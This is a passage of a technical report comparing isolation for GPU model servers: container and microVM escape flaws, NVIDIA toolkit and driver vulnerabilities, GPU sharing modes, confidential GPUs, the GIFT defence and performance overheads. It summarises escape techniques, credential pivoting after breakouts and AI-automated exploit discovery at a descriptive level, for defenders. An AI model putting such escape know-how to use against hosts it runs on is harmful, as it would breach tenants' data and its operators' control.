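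In November, researchers disclosed CVE-2026-99312, which affects AMD hosts and again requires nested virtualisation and root in a guest. They tested it through cloud provider DigitalOcean's bug bounty programme. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288* reports that they read about 127 GB of one host's memory and made a small, controlled change to it. An attacker could have read other customers' data the same way, but nobody has reported an attack outside research.

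Kata needs nested virtualisation to run on rented virtual machines, but a provider that offers it exposes the code that implements it to every customer on the host. A company that rents a whole physical machine can run Kata with nested virtualisation turned off.

### PwnEscape

The PwnEscape flaw (CVE-2026-99999) was in the host kernel's networking code, which handles packets from a guest's virtual network card. Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* traces it back to 2008. It didn't depend on nested virtualisation, and Firecracker's small size gave no protection because the faulty code was outside Firecracker.

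Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found PwnEscape, a Linux kernel vulnerability, during a public challenge to break out of sandboxes run by the cloud company Vercel. Vercel gives each customer's code its own Firecracker microVM and treats that as the security boundary, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that on Vercel's live service, each packet could leak about 32 bytes of the host's memory, enough to hold an encryption key. Vercel said no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. Yibelo also crashed a host and ran code on one as root, but only on his own machines.

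A properly configured Firecracker host is in less danger than Yibelo's root demonstration suggests. iTnews notes that he ran Firecracker as root and without its jailer, which is not how operators are meant to use it. With the jailer, he would have taken over a process with few privileges and few permitted system calls. But the jailer can't prevent the memory leak, because that happens in the host kernel. An attacker who can also change the host's memory might find another way past the jailer, although Yibelo did not demonstrate one.

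AWS said that EC2 (its virtual machine service), Lambda and Fargate were unaffected and that their customers didn't need to do anything. That assurance didn't cover Vercel, which rents physical machines from AWS but runs Firecracker on them itself. Anyone running their own KVM hosts with this kind of network card had to patch the host kernel and reboot, since no change inside a guest could fix the problem. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the hosting company Netcup began rebooting its servers, while its competitor Hetzner first installed a temporary filter. The Hacker News found no reports of real attacks. The kernel fix is deliberately partial, and its author said a fuller check should follow.

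Some of the scores and version numbers below come from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), Arnold's *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (2026) and Root.cz's *Januscape*. The ranges reflect different scoring systems and assumptions about what the attacker already controls.

| Flaw | Location | Severity | Some fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-1386 | Firecracker's jailer | 6.0 | Firecracker 1.13.2, 1.14.1 |
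| CVE-2026-5747 | Firecracker's PCI support | 7.5 to 8.7 | Firecracker 1.14.4, 1.15.1 |
| Januscape | KVM on Intel and AMD | 7.8 to 9.3 | Linux 6.12.95, 6.18.38, 7.1.3 |
| CVE-2026-99312 | KVM on AMD | 7.8 to 8.8 | Linux 6.12.118, 6.18.64, 7.3.5 |
| PwnEscape | Host networking code | 8.8 to 9.3 | Linux 6.12.113, 6.18.57, 7.2.11 |

Virtual machines don't guarantee isolation, but their record is better than that of containers. Several of these flaws can be exploited only when a feature that an operator can turn off is enabled, and there are no reports of criminals using any of the five. The lack of reports is limited evidence of safety, because a working escape from a virtual machine is valuable enough that attackers are likely to use it sparingly, and a victim who sees only the inside of a guest machine may never notice.

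### gVisor's record

The developers of gVisor publish a list of serious vulnerabilities, drawn mainly from Google's security bulletins for GKE, and record whether gVisor would have stopped each one. By their count, it would have stopped all 28 from 2025 and 24 of the 25 listed for 2026 by August. The exception was a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU software. The list includes Fragnesia and Januscape but predates PwnEscape.

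These numbers come from the gVisor project itself. The list mostly contains flaws in the Linux kernel, which gVisor keeps away from programs, so a high score is expected. The score doesn't measure how many exploitable flaws gVisor's own kernel contains. In PwnEscape's case, gVisor builds the network packets itself, so an attacker would probably have had to take over gVisor's Sentry first.

Direct tests are rare. In one, Declaw, which sells Firecracker sandboxes for AI agents, tried DirtyFrag on a deliberately unpatched kernel inside one of its sandboxes. ShivamNayak11 reports in *Dirty Frag* that the boundary held, as the design predicts, though Declaw has a commercial interest in that result.

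### What AI changes

AI contributed to several of the year's discoveries, and the clearest figures come from OpenAI. In mid-October, OpenAI used an automated pipeline, built on an unreleased model, to look for bugs in the Linux kernel. According to Hackaday, the pipeline found 2,300 possible bugs, reproduced 1,700 of them and produced 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user root access. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per exploit.

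This is a much better measure of danger than Depthfirst's count, because each of the 948 exploits worked. But OpenAI tested them on an ordinary desktop installation, where a user can reach far more of the kernel than a process in a hardened container can. Even if only 1% of them worked from such a container, an attacker would have about nine ways to escape it.

AI also makes it easier to attack virtual machines. Yibelo's team found PwnEscape in three days with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and spent less than $700 on the model. That figure leaves out the time of the researchers, who directed the work and checked its results, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's average.

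The long-term effect may differ between the two boundaries. Firecracker is small enough for defenders to search repeatedly until new flaws become rare. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines and grows with every release. AI can help its developers remove bugs faster, but they will probably take much longer to run out of them. But a search of Firecracker alone would have missed PwnEscape, so defenders also have to search the parts of the host kernel that a guest can reach.

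For containers, the more immediate change is that more people can write an exploit. *Do containers still contain?* argues that container breakouts used to take a skilled specialist a lot of time, which limited their use, and that AI tools have removed much of that obstacle. Operators can no longer rely on attackers lacking the skill to exploit a known kernel flaw.

### Patch delay

Finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they can install the fixes. A Linux fix normally appears first in the kernel's public source code. Each distribution then has to test it and release a package, and the operator has to install that package and reboot. In the meantime, attackers can study the public fix to work out the flaw and exploit it on systems that haven't been updated.

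| Flaw | Boundary at risk | Fix published | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-23111 | Container | February 5 | Full exploit published June 8 |
| CVE-2026-80521 | Container | August 6 | Ubuntu still unpatched September 23 |
| PwnEscape | Virtual machine | October 8 | Ubuntu and SUSE still preparing fixes at the end of October |
| CVE-2026-98432 | Any kernel reachable over the network | Mid-October | Ubuntu and Red Hat still unpatched October 31 |
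| CVE-2026-99312 | Virtual machine | November 17 | Ubuntu and Red Hat still preparing fixes November 25 |

Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* describes CVE-2026-23111, a container escape. Operators had four months between the fix and the exploit. For CVE-2026-80521, Depthfirst published exploit code for Ubuntu 47 days after the fix, before Ubuntu had released a patch. An Ubuntu administrator who installed every update on the day it came out would still have been vulnerable.

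Cloud providers can also be slow to deliver fixes. AWS fixed the runc flaws for new Fargate tasks on November 5, 2025, the day the flaws became public. Customers with SageMaker inference endpoints, the part of AWS most relevant to a model server, had to wait until November 25.

A company that patches containers quickly can be vulnerable for fewer days than one that patches microVMs slowly. As a rough example, suppose that in one year five flaws let an intruder out of a hardened container and one lets an intruder out of a microVM. A team that takes 30 days to patch each flaw is vulnerable for up to 150 days with containers and 30 days with microVMs. If it patches within three days, those totals fall to 15 and 3.

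But few companies can patch in three days when their distribution takes seven weeks to release a fix. They can disable unused modules, tighten system call filters or build their own kernels, but all of these take skill. They have more control over which isolation boundary they use. Red Hat similarly argues that responding to flaws one at a time is a weak strategy, pointing to the spring of 2026, when four major flaws of the same type appeared in about two weeks.

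With a microVM, the company has to patch a guest kernel as well as the host's. A late patch to the guest becomes less serious, but patches to the host remain urgent. On a rented node, the company relies on its provider to patch the physical host.

### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence would come from testing the same model server under every runtime, with the same hardware, kernel version and patch date. Testers would give an attacker control of the server process and measure how often the attacker reached the host. They would test gVisor, Kata with each of its virtual machine monitors, and a hardened container with and without a user namespace.

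OpenAI's 948 exploits would be ideal for the first half of such a test. The case for containers would be much stronger if only a handful worked from inside a hardened container, whereas if hundreds did, it would be hard to defend a shared kernel as a barrier against hostile code. However, the exploits target an ordinary Linux kernel, so they would make gVisor and microVMs look safer than they are. The second half should therefore give an AI system the same budget to find new escapes from each runtime.

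Even that test would measure only how hard it is to escape, not how often attackers try. To measure how often they try, companies would have to publish what intruders did after breaking into model servers. If most intruders took a storage key and left, the money for a stronger boundary might be better spent on credentials and network rules.

Some people judge by bounty prices instead. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest, has historically paid $20,000 for gaining root through a Linux kernel flaw. Google paid Kim $250,000 for Januscape, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026) reports a $200,000 award for an attack across tenants on VMware's hypervisor. The roughly tenfold gap suggests that buyers consider escapes from virtual machines rarer, more damaging or both.

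Prices don't show which of those explanations is right, and they also depend on the sponsor's budget. Yibelo received $50,000 for PwnEscape, a fifth of Kim's award, because that was the most Vercel's challenge offered for one report. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* quotes an engineer who thought the flaw could sell for $1 million on the black market. Prices also don't measure what it takes to find a flaw. Finding this one took three days' work and less than $700 in model fees.

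A bounty payout is more informative than the amount offered. Vercel paid only when a researcher showed the boundary breaking, not for findings from code analysis alone, so its award to Yibelo is solid evidence of a failure. A two-week challenge that nobody won would have been much weaker evidence of safety. Bounties would be more useful for choosing between runtimes if one sponsor offered the same sum for escaping each one and published how many teams had tried and failed.

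## Does sharing a GPU undo the isolation?

Most of the flaws compared so far would affect a server with or without a GPU. Adding a GPU gives the container direct access to a large driver in the host's kernel. The operator can't block that access because the model server needs it. Sharing the GPU with other tenants adds further risks, which depend on how the operator divides it.

### How a GPU reaches a container

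NVIDIA's driver consists of a part that runs inside the kernel and a set of libraries that programs such as vLLM load. The libraries communicate with the kernel part through device files, which include `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia-uvm` and a numbered file for each GPU, such as `/dev/nvidia0`. When vLLM needs GPU memory, for example, the libraries send an `ioctl` request through one of these files.

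A container needs both the device files and the libraries to use the GPU. The libraries have to match the driver on the node. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that NVIDIA may change the format of the requests between the libraries and the driver from one release to the next. The same image may run on nodes with different driver releases, so software on the host adds the node's libraries to each container as it starts.

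That software is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which runs as root on the host before the server's own process starts. In its older mode, the container runtime calls a hook, a separate program that mounts the files. The gVisor code change *feat(nvproxy): support nvidia-container-runtime csv mode* adapts gVisor to newer modes, which, instead of using a hook, list the devices and mounts in the container's specification. The runtime then sets them up like any others. CDI, the device standard involved in one of the containerd flaws, works this way.

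A GPU container therefore depends on more host code than an ordinary one. The toolkit uses root privileges to process files from the container's image, and the driver runs in the kernel, where it processes requests from the running server. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the CUDA driver at 1.4 million lines, about eight times as many as Firecracker and KVM had together in 2020.

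### Flaws in the Container Toolkit

Since 2024, NVIDIA has had to fix a series of serious flaws in the toolkit.

| Flaw | Became public | Severity | Fixed in toolkit version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Autumn 2024 | High | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in NVIDIA Container Toolkit, could let a specially crafted container image access the host's filesystem. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) warned that an attacker could then run code on the host. According to AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, the flaw didn't affect setups that used the Container Device Interface (CDI). A separate AVID (2026) record describes CVE-2025-23359, which also let a crafted image access the host's files.

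CVE-2025-23266 was a flaw in how the NVIDIA Container Toolkit handled hooks, and it could give a malicious container full root access to the host. Wiz's researchers won $30,000 for exploiting it at Pwn2Own Berlin. SecurityWeek reports that the flaw is most dangerous on cloud services where customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines.

CVE-2026-24260 affects every toolkit version up to 1.19.0. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) also lists NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs GPU software on Kubernetes nodes, as affected up to version 26.3.1. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround that meets the company's standards, so administrators had to wait for the update. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the fixed package for Amazon Linux to July 20, which was 19 days after the flaw became public.

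In all of these vulnerabilities except CVE-2025-23266, the toolkit checks that something is safe, but it may change before the toolkit uses it. NVIDIA has fixed this kind of mistake three times in under two years, so operators should plan for it to happen again.

### What Wiz reached at Replicate and DigitalOcean

Wiz researchers Ben-Sasson and Riancho used CVE-2024-0132 to test two services that run customers' containers. At Replicate, which hosts AI models, they escaped to the node and found the password for a central database that queued work for all the models. An attacker could have used the password to read or interfere with other customers' prompts and answers, including those of private models.

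At Paperspace, DigitalOcean's GPU service, the node held powerful Kubernetes credentials for a cluster of more than 700 nodes. The credentials gave access to customers' secrets, source code and models. The researchers reported both problems and worked with the companies and NVIDIA to fix them.

In both tests, the researchers gained access to only one node through the toolkit flaw, then reached the rest using credentials they found there. A virtual machine around each customer's container could have stopped the escape, and more restricted credentials would have limited the damage considerably.

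The researchers summed up the attack's condition as "If you control the container image – you win". The example company builds and signs its own images, so an intruder who broke into its model server through a prompt couldn't have used CVE-2024-0132. The public records are less clear about whether CVE-2026-24260 also requires a malicious image. NVIDIA scored its severity assuming an attacker who has limited privileges and needs no help from another user. AWS scored it slightly lower, at 8.3, assuming an attacker who has no privileges and needs another user to act, perhaps by starting a malicious image. The company should therefore install the fix for CVE-2026-24260 promptly, even though it trusts its images.

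### Driver flaws need no special image

An intruder in the model server can already send requests to the GPU driver, no matter who built the image. In May 2026, NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its GPU drivers and related software, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, has a severity score of 8.8 and could let an attacker run code or gain privileges. The vulnerability database GCVE lists no known exploitation.

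CVE-2026-24190 is a vulnerability in the kernel layer of NVIDIA's display driver on Windows and Linux. stack.watch's *GPU Resource Leak in NVIDIA Display Driver Kernel Mode Layer* (2026) describes a low-complexity attack that needs only local access and limited privileges. Running the server as user 1001 with no capabilities probably wouldn't prevent it, because the server still needs access to the driver.

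NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists fixes for three series of Linux drivers, in versions 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01. OSG (2026), a network that pools research computing, told its sites to first update shared GPU machines and machines that run other people's code. Some updates require rebooting the machine or restarting the GPU workloads, so the example company would have to take its assistant offline briefly or move it to a second GPU.

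### Five ways to divide a GPU

The example's model uses 16 GB of an 80 GB GPU, so the company may want to run another workload on the same GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs support several ways of sharing, which differ greatly in how well they separate tenants.

| Method | Memory | Compute | Faults | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate addresses, no caps | Tenants take turns | One tenant can disrupt others | Each tenant slows the others |
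| Multi-Process Service | Separate addresses, optional caps | Tenants run at once, optional caps | A serious error can stop everyone | Each tenant slows the others |
| MIG | Own slice | Own slice | Mostly contained | Small effects through shared parts |
| Virtual GPU | Fixed share | Turns, or a MIG slice | Mostly contained | As for time-slicing or MIG |
| Passthrough | Whole GPU | Whole GPU | Contained | No other tenant on the GPU |

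With time-slicing, programs take turns using the whole GPU. Each has its own memory addresses, so it can't normally read another's data, but nothing stops it from filling the memory. In the example, vLLM reserves 72 GB by default, and a second server wouldn't start until the company lowered that amount. If both servers were busy, a token that took 20 milliseconds on an unshared GPU would take about 40. A tenant could also learn when its neighbour was busy by measuring how long its own work took.

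NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs on the GPU at once, so one can use capacity that another leaves idle. The operator can cap each program's memory and share of the processors. But a serious GPU error in one program can stop all the others. The company could reasonably use MPS for the assistant and a small search model of its own, but not for programs belonging to two customers who don't trust each other.

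MIG divides the hardware itself. The example's GPU could be split into two 40 GB slices, each with its own memory and processors. A server in one slice would have 20 GB left after loading its weights and allowing for vLLM's default margin, enough for four requests of 32,768 tokens. Two servers could handle eight such requests in total, compared with 12 for one server on the whole GPU, because each of the two needs its own copy of the weights.

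In containers, MIG tenants still share the host's driver, so the effects of a flaw in that driver can cross from one slice to another. Cybersecurity Help also describes a flaw in MIG itself, CVE-2026-24197, another of the May flaws, which could corrupt data or hang the GPU when someone changed the slices. Even on a patched driver, it is prudent to change slices only when no tenant is running.

Virtual GPUs divide one card among several virtual machines. Cozystack's *Running VMs with GPU Passthrough and vGPU* shows how the card presents several virtual devices and the operator assigns each to a different machine. According to Cozystack's *NVIDIA vGPU for Virtual Machines*, this is the only method NVIDIA supports on current data-centre GPUs. Each machine loads its own driver, but all depend on the host's virtual GPU manager. If the company put its assistant and a customer's model in separate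 virtual machines, each would get a fixed amount of memory and its own kernel.

Attackers can also target the manager. Two of the May flaws were specific to it. One of them, CVE-2026-24201, is hard to exploit and mainly threatens availability, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA vGPU Software OOB Access in Virtual GPU Manager (CVE-2026-24201)* (2026). GCVE also lists the manager among the software affected by CVE-2026-24187.

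Passthrough gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine. Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough* explains that the host's GPU driver releases the card and the virtual machine controls it directly. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) restricts which parts of the host's memory the card can reach. The assistant would have all 80 GB to itself. But before a provider gives the same card to another customer, it has to clear the card's memory and check that nobody has altered the firmware.

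### GPU support in gVisor

gVisor normally handles a program's system calls itself, but it doesn't contain a copy of NVIDIA's driver. Its GPU component, nvproxy, copies each `ioctl` request into the Sentry, translates any memory addresses or file references, and makes a matching request to the host's driver. It forwards only requests that gVisor's developers have added to a list for that driver version. A seccomp filter blocks the rest, even if an attacker takes over the Sentry.

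This protects the example's node from most flaws in Linux, including Copy Fail, but much less from flaws in the GPU driver. If nvproxy forwards a request that triggers a driver flaw, the attack can reach the host's kernel. gVisor also doesn't check the memory buffers that the GPU reads and writes directly. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), the original design document, rules out separating GPU workloads from each other beyond what the driver and hardware already do.

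The version list can also delay patches. The host's driver must exactly match a version gVisor supports, and gVisor's developers follow the versions available on GKE. An operator who wanted NVIDIA's May fixes might have had to upgrade gVisor first, or wait for a release that supported the patched driver.

gVisor's developers warn that GPU support may not work on clusters outside GKE, because nvproxy isn't integrated with NVIDIA's usual Kubernetes device plugin. Nvproxy also leaves out the device files that control MIG. The example company should test gVisor on its own nodes before relying on it, especially if it plans to use MIG slices.

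### GPU support in Kata Containers

Kata can move the GPU driver out of the host's kernel. In March 2026, NVIDIA announced GPU support for Kata, which Help Net Security reports it developed with CNCF's Confidential Containers community. The documentation from Kata Containers describes how a pod gets its GPU:

1. NVIDIA's GPU Operator detaches the GPU from the host's ordinary driver and reserves it for passthrough.
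2. Kubernetes assigns the GPU to a pod, and Kata's runtime asks the kubelet which one it chose.
3. Kata starts a virtual machine with that GPU already attached, using QEMU.
4. Inside the virtual machine, a small start-up program finds the GPU, loads NVIDIA's driver and creates the device files.
5. Kata's agent adds the device files and libraries to the container and starts the model server.

An attacker who exploited CVE-2026-24187 from this server would probably take over the virtual machine's kernel, not the node's. They would still need a flaw in QEMU, KVM or the passthrough mechanism to reach the host. This setup protects against driver flaws much better than gVisor does, although QEMU is far larger than Firecracker.

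The pod's manifest needs only a few changes:

```yaml
spec:
  runtimeClassName: kata-qemu-nvidia-gpu
  containers:
  - name: model-server
    resources:
      limits:
        nvidia.com/pgpu: "1"             # one whole physical GPU
```

The example namespace's quota counts `nvidia.com/gpu`, so the company would have to add a limit on `nvidia.com/pgpu`. Otherwise, a team could request as many passthrough GPUs as the cluster had. The company would also need to rent whole physical machines, because Kata's guide is written for nodes that don't run on top of another hypervisor.

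Kata's guide covers only whole GPUs. In a talk reported by Superuser, NVIDIA engineer Zvonko Kaiser described other options, with one pod using MIG and another using a time-sliced virtual GPU. NVIDIA's main instructions don't cover sharing a GPU between Kata pods, so operators who want to do this should confirm that it works on their hardware.

### GPU support in Firecracker

Firecracker had no GPU support in its official releases as of June 2026. Its optional PCI support covers only virtual devices, and the release notes for version 1.16.0 contain no mention of passthrough.

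In April, a developer started work on proposed code that would let a guest control a physical device, and the draft documentation names GPUs as one use (ShadowCurse, 2026). The proposal was still open on June 12, and its tests used a storage drive. The draft requires an IOMMU, because without one a device could read or change any of the host's memory.

The proposal also rules out snapshots of any virtual machine with such a device, because Firecracker can't save the device's internal state. A serverless platform would therefore have to load the weights each time it started a model server, instead of restoring a saved copy. For now, a company that wants a microVM around a GPU server is better off with Kata and QEMU.

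### What confidential GPUs protect

In all these designs, the operator of the physical host can read the model server's memory. Confidential computing aims to prevent this. AMD and Intel processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it, and NVIDIA has extended the protection to its GPUs, starting with the H100.

The H100 encrypts data travelling between the processor and the GPU in both directions, according to ACM Queue. Data inside the GPU is unencrypted while the model runs, but hardware controls block the host from reading it. Shi and colleagues describe the memory as resistant to common physical attack tools.

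The GPU also measures its firmware as it boots and signs a report of those measurements. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes how the virtual machine sends this report, along with similar evidence from the processor, to a remote verifier. The verifier releases a secret only if the evidence passes.

In the example, the company would encrypt its 16 GB of weights and leave the key with the verifier. A cloud employee who copied the files from storage would get only encrypted data. If the same employee started the model on an ordinary virtual machine, the verifier would not release the key.

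NVIDIA designed this arrangement to protect model secrets from cluster and node administrators. Its threat model also treats the host's operating system, hypervisor and cloud provider as potential attackers. The first general release uses Kata to run each pod in a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list the H100, H200, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 as supported GPUs. Every GPU on the host must be in confidential mode. The release supports passthrough but doesn't list MIG or virtual GPUs, so the company would have to give the assistant a whole GPU.

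That release includes GPU Operator 26.3.1, which CVE-2026-24260 affects. A node used only for passthrough may not run the vulnerable toolkit, but operators should still install a newer version.

Confidential mode doesn't protect the prompts from a flaw in vLLM, because vLLM runs inside the protected virtual machine. Attestation wouldn't detect an attacker who took over vLLM, because it checks which software started, not what happened to it afterward.

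People with access to the node can still stop the virtual machine, slow it down or see how much traffic it sends. They may also be able to read its data by using Kubernetes to run a command inside the container. Kata's guide shows how to attach a policy that restricts these commands, and the company should use such a policy to block shell access. Any engineer the policy exempts can still read all the data the model server can.

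A confidential GPU offers a company protection from its cloud provider that an ordinary container or virtual machine can't. It does little against the more likely attacker in the example, someone who sends a malicious request to the model server.

### Leaks between users of one model server

MIG, virtual GPUs and confidential mode can't separate users who share one vLLM process, because the kernel and the GPU treat all their requests as coming from the same program.

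The best-known leak is the timing signal from vLLM's prefix cache, which stores recently processed prompt openings. If the example's GPU processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second, a 2,000-token opening takes 0.2 seconds the first time and almost no time when it is in the cache.

The signal matters most for prompts with a predictable form, such as a standard letter in which only the customer's name and diagnosis change. An attacker who knows the letter could test likely names. Using a separate secret value for each tenant, which vLLM supports, prevents this, but shared text must then be stored once per tenant.

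Keeping separate copies takes little extra memory in the example. A 2,000-token opening takes about 0.26 GB of cache, so copies for ten tenants would use 2.6 GB, or about 5% of the space available. Separate copies of long shared documents would use more memory. The secret value also doesn't protect against a bug in the cache or an intruder who controls vLLM.

A bug of this kind exposed conversations in 2023, when a fault in a caching system let some ChatGPT users see the titles and histories of other users' chats. OpenAI took the service offline to fix it.

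Shi and colleagues demonstrated a more serious leak inside the GPU. They used a flaw in vLLM versions before 0.8.0 to take over the server in a test with two users, Alice and Bob. Each user introduced themselves to the model, and both received a reply addressed to Alice. The server had used her data from the GPU's cache to answer Bob. The GPU ran only its normal programs, so a tool that looked for malicious GPU code would have found nothing.

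### How GIFT tracks each user's data

GIFT, a defence proposed by Shi and colleagues in August 2026, is designed for cases where an attacker may control the whole model server. vLLM mostly decides where data goes without needing to read it, so GIFT gives it only encrypted text and puts a small program, the monitor, in charge of the GPU.

The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key. vLLM schedules the encrypted request as usual, then calls the monitor, a separate virtual machine with sole access to the GPU, to run each step. The monitor decrypts the tokens, copies them into GPU memory and records which user owns each region. When the answer is ready, the monitor encrypts its tokens with the owner's key before returning them to vLLM.

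If a compromised server labels Alice's prompt as Bob's, the monitor tries to decrypt it with Bob's key and fails. If the server requests a calculation that mixes the two users' data, the monitor rejects it. This would have blocked the Alice and Bob attack.

Tracking ownership on a GPU is usually slow. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier system that checked every instruction, which slowed programs by a factor of 2.5 to 5.7. GIFT instead analyzes in advance how data moves through each GPU program and reduces the result to a short rule.

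One such program adds the same model parameters to every row of a table, where each row belongs to one user. With *B* rows of *H* numbers, checking every instruction takes 7 × *B* × *H* operations, while GIFT's rule takes 2 × *B* + 1. For 12 users and rows of 4,096 numbers, that is 25 operations instead of 344,064. The monitor checks the rule on the ordinary processor while the GPU is still busy with earlier work, so most of the checking time adds no delay.

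Shi and colleagues tested GIFT with two model servers, vLLM and DistServe. They also built GIFT-CC, which runs the monitor in a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU. The table shows the largest throughput loss in their main tests.

| Version and hardware | Compared with | vLLM | DistServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT, NVIDIA A800 | Unprotected server | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| GIFT-CC, one H100 | Unprotected server | 3.2% | 6.7% |
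| GIFT-CC, one H100 | Same server in confidential mode | 1.7% | 2.4% |

The loss rose to 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which the server drafts several tokens with little compute and the main model checks them together. Almost all of that came from NVIDIA's confidential mode, since GIFT-CC was at most 2.1% slower than an unmodified server in the same mode. The monitor needed up to 1.24 extra processor cores and less than 130 MB of memory.

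These overheads are small for protection against a fully compromised model server, but the tests probably leave out one of the largest. GIFT requires each piece of private data in GPU memory to have a single owner, which appears to prevent users from sharing cached prompts. Shi and colleagues don't list prefix caching among the features they turned on. At Pegatron, where most prompt tokens came from the cache, losing the part of the cache that developers shared could add far more than 4% overhead.

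Stopping that sharing would also remove the main timing signal from the prefix cache. Shi and colleagues don't claim this benefit. They exclude timing attacks and other side channels from GIFT's goals, along with attacks that slow the service down or corrupt its answers.

The monitor has only 5,600 lines of code, but it depends on a Linux kernel and NVIDIA's driver. Shi and colleagues defend this dependence partly by saying CUDA has had no public vulnerabilities in the past decade. That claim is hard to reconcile with the driver flaws of May 2026, unless it covers only the CUDA libraries. Developers also have to prepare a rule for every new kind of GPU program, partly by hand. The existing rules cover 29 kinds, enough for common models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

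The example company would have a more basic problem with GIFT, which hides prompts and the model's output from the server. The company's gateway has to read prompts to filter them, and some program outside the GPU has to read the output to carry out the assistant's requests to look up customer records and send email. The company would have to move these jobs into the monitor or onto users' devices. If it needed to separate two customers soon, it could instead run one vLLM server for each in its own MIG slice, which would keep their caches apart without changing vLLM.

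## What does stronger isolation cost?

In published tests of models that fit on one GPU, a virtual machine typically reduces throughput by a few percent. This gives little support to the complaint, often made by defenders of containers, that stronger barriers are too slow for AI models. Their complaint that stronger barriers are wasteful is better supported, since idle GPUs and engineers' time can cost far more than lost speed. The effect of confidential mode is the hardest to estimate, with measured performance losses ranging from almost nothing to 39%.

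### Speed once the model is running

Most tests of virtual machines compare them with bare metal, a physical machine without a hypervisor. An ordinary container should perform about as well as bare metal, because its programs run directly on the host's kernel.

OpenNebula's *Virtualizing NVIDIA GB200 NVL4* reports that vLLM's throughput in a virtual machine with GPU passthrough stayed within 4% of bare metal. The tests used a single GB200 GPU, both whole and in MIG slices, and three models of 2.7 to 13 billion weights. VMware, which makes virtualisation software, as OpenNebula does, reports results on par with bare metal in an industry benchmark. dstack found almost no difference on AMD's MI300X, in a test that a GPU rental company supported.

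*Impact of GPU Virtualization on LLM Inference Performance* (Pan, 2026), from a university computing centre in Stuttgart, is the most useful independent check, though its results for A100 GPUs are preliminary. The first token took between 1.9% and 18.2% longer in a virtual machine, depending on the model and load, but later tokens came at almost the same speed. Two GPUs couldn't communicate directly inside the virtual machine, and the bandwidth between them fell from 14 GB/s to 1.2 GB/s. The example's model fits on one GPU, so the company wouldn't have this problem. Training may slow down more than inference. *MaLV-OS* (2025) found that training was 13% slower on average with passthrough, across one to eight GPUs.

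Kata also uses passthrough, so these results are the best available guide to its speed. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of a language model on a GPU under Kata or gVisor.

Confidential mode has more published tests, but their results differ. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a loss below 10% for Llama 2 7B under vLLM on an H100, and a smaller loss with larger batches. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. They calculate these gaps as a percentage of the slower, confidential server's throughput. As a percentage of the normal server's throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

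*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports both the best and the worst results. On a B200, the standard version of SGLang lost 34% to 39% of its throughput with a model of 8 billion weights. A patched version lost less than 1% in the main test with a model of 72 billion weights, although the loss reached 6.5% with some long prompts and answers.

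| Test | Model and GPU | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenNebula, passthrough | Three models, GB200 | Bare metal | Throughput within 4% |
| Pan, virtual machine | Qwen 3.5-27B, A100 | Bare metal | First token 1.9% to 5.4% later |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Llama 2 7B, H100 | Non-confidential GPU | Under 10% slower |
| Wang and colleagues, confidential | Mistral-7B, H100 | Non-confidential mode | Throughput 15.0% lower, first token 21.8% later |
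| Wang and colleagues, confidential | Qwen3-30B-A3B, H100 | Non-confidential mode | Throughput 17.5% lower, first token 27.8% later |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B, B200 | Non-confidential mode | Throughput 34% to 39% lower |
| Asad and Grunseid, patched SGLang | Qwen2.5-72B, B200 | Non-confidential mode | Usually under 1% lower |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which probably benefits from a low figure, but they also published and explained the bad results. NVIDIA has been less open. According to Tinfoil (2026), a confidential computing company, NVIDIA promises "nearly identical throughput" on this generation of GPUs in its technical brief but doesn't publish the measurements.

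### Why work on the GPU loses less

A sandbox or virtual machine mainly adds time when a program requests something from outside, and adds almost no time while the GPU multiplies numbers already in its own memory. Suppose the example's server takes 20 milliseconds and 20 system calls to produce a token, and a sandbox adds 10 microseconds to each call. The token would take 20.2 milliseconds, or 1% longer. A small web server that makes 20 calls in 0.2 milliseconds of work would take twice as long.

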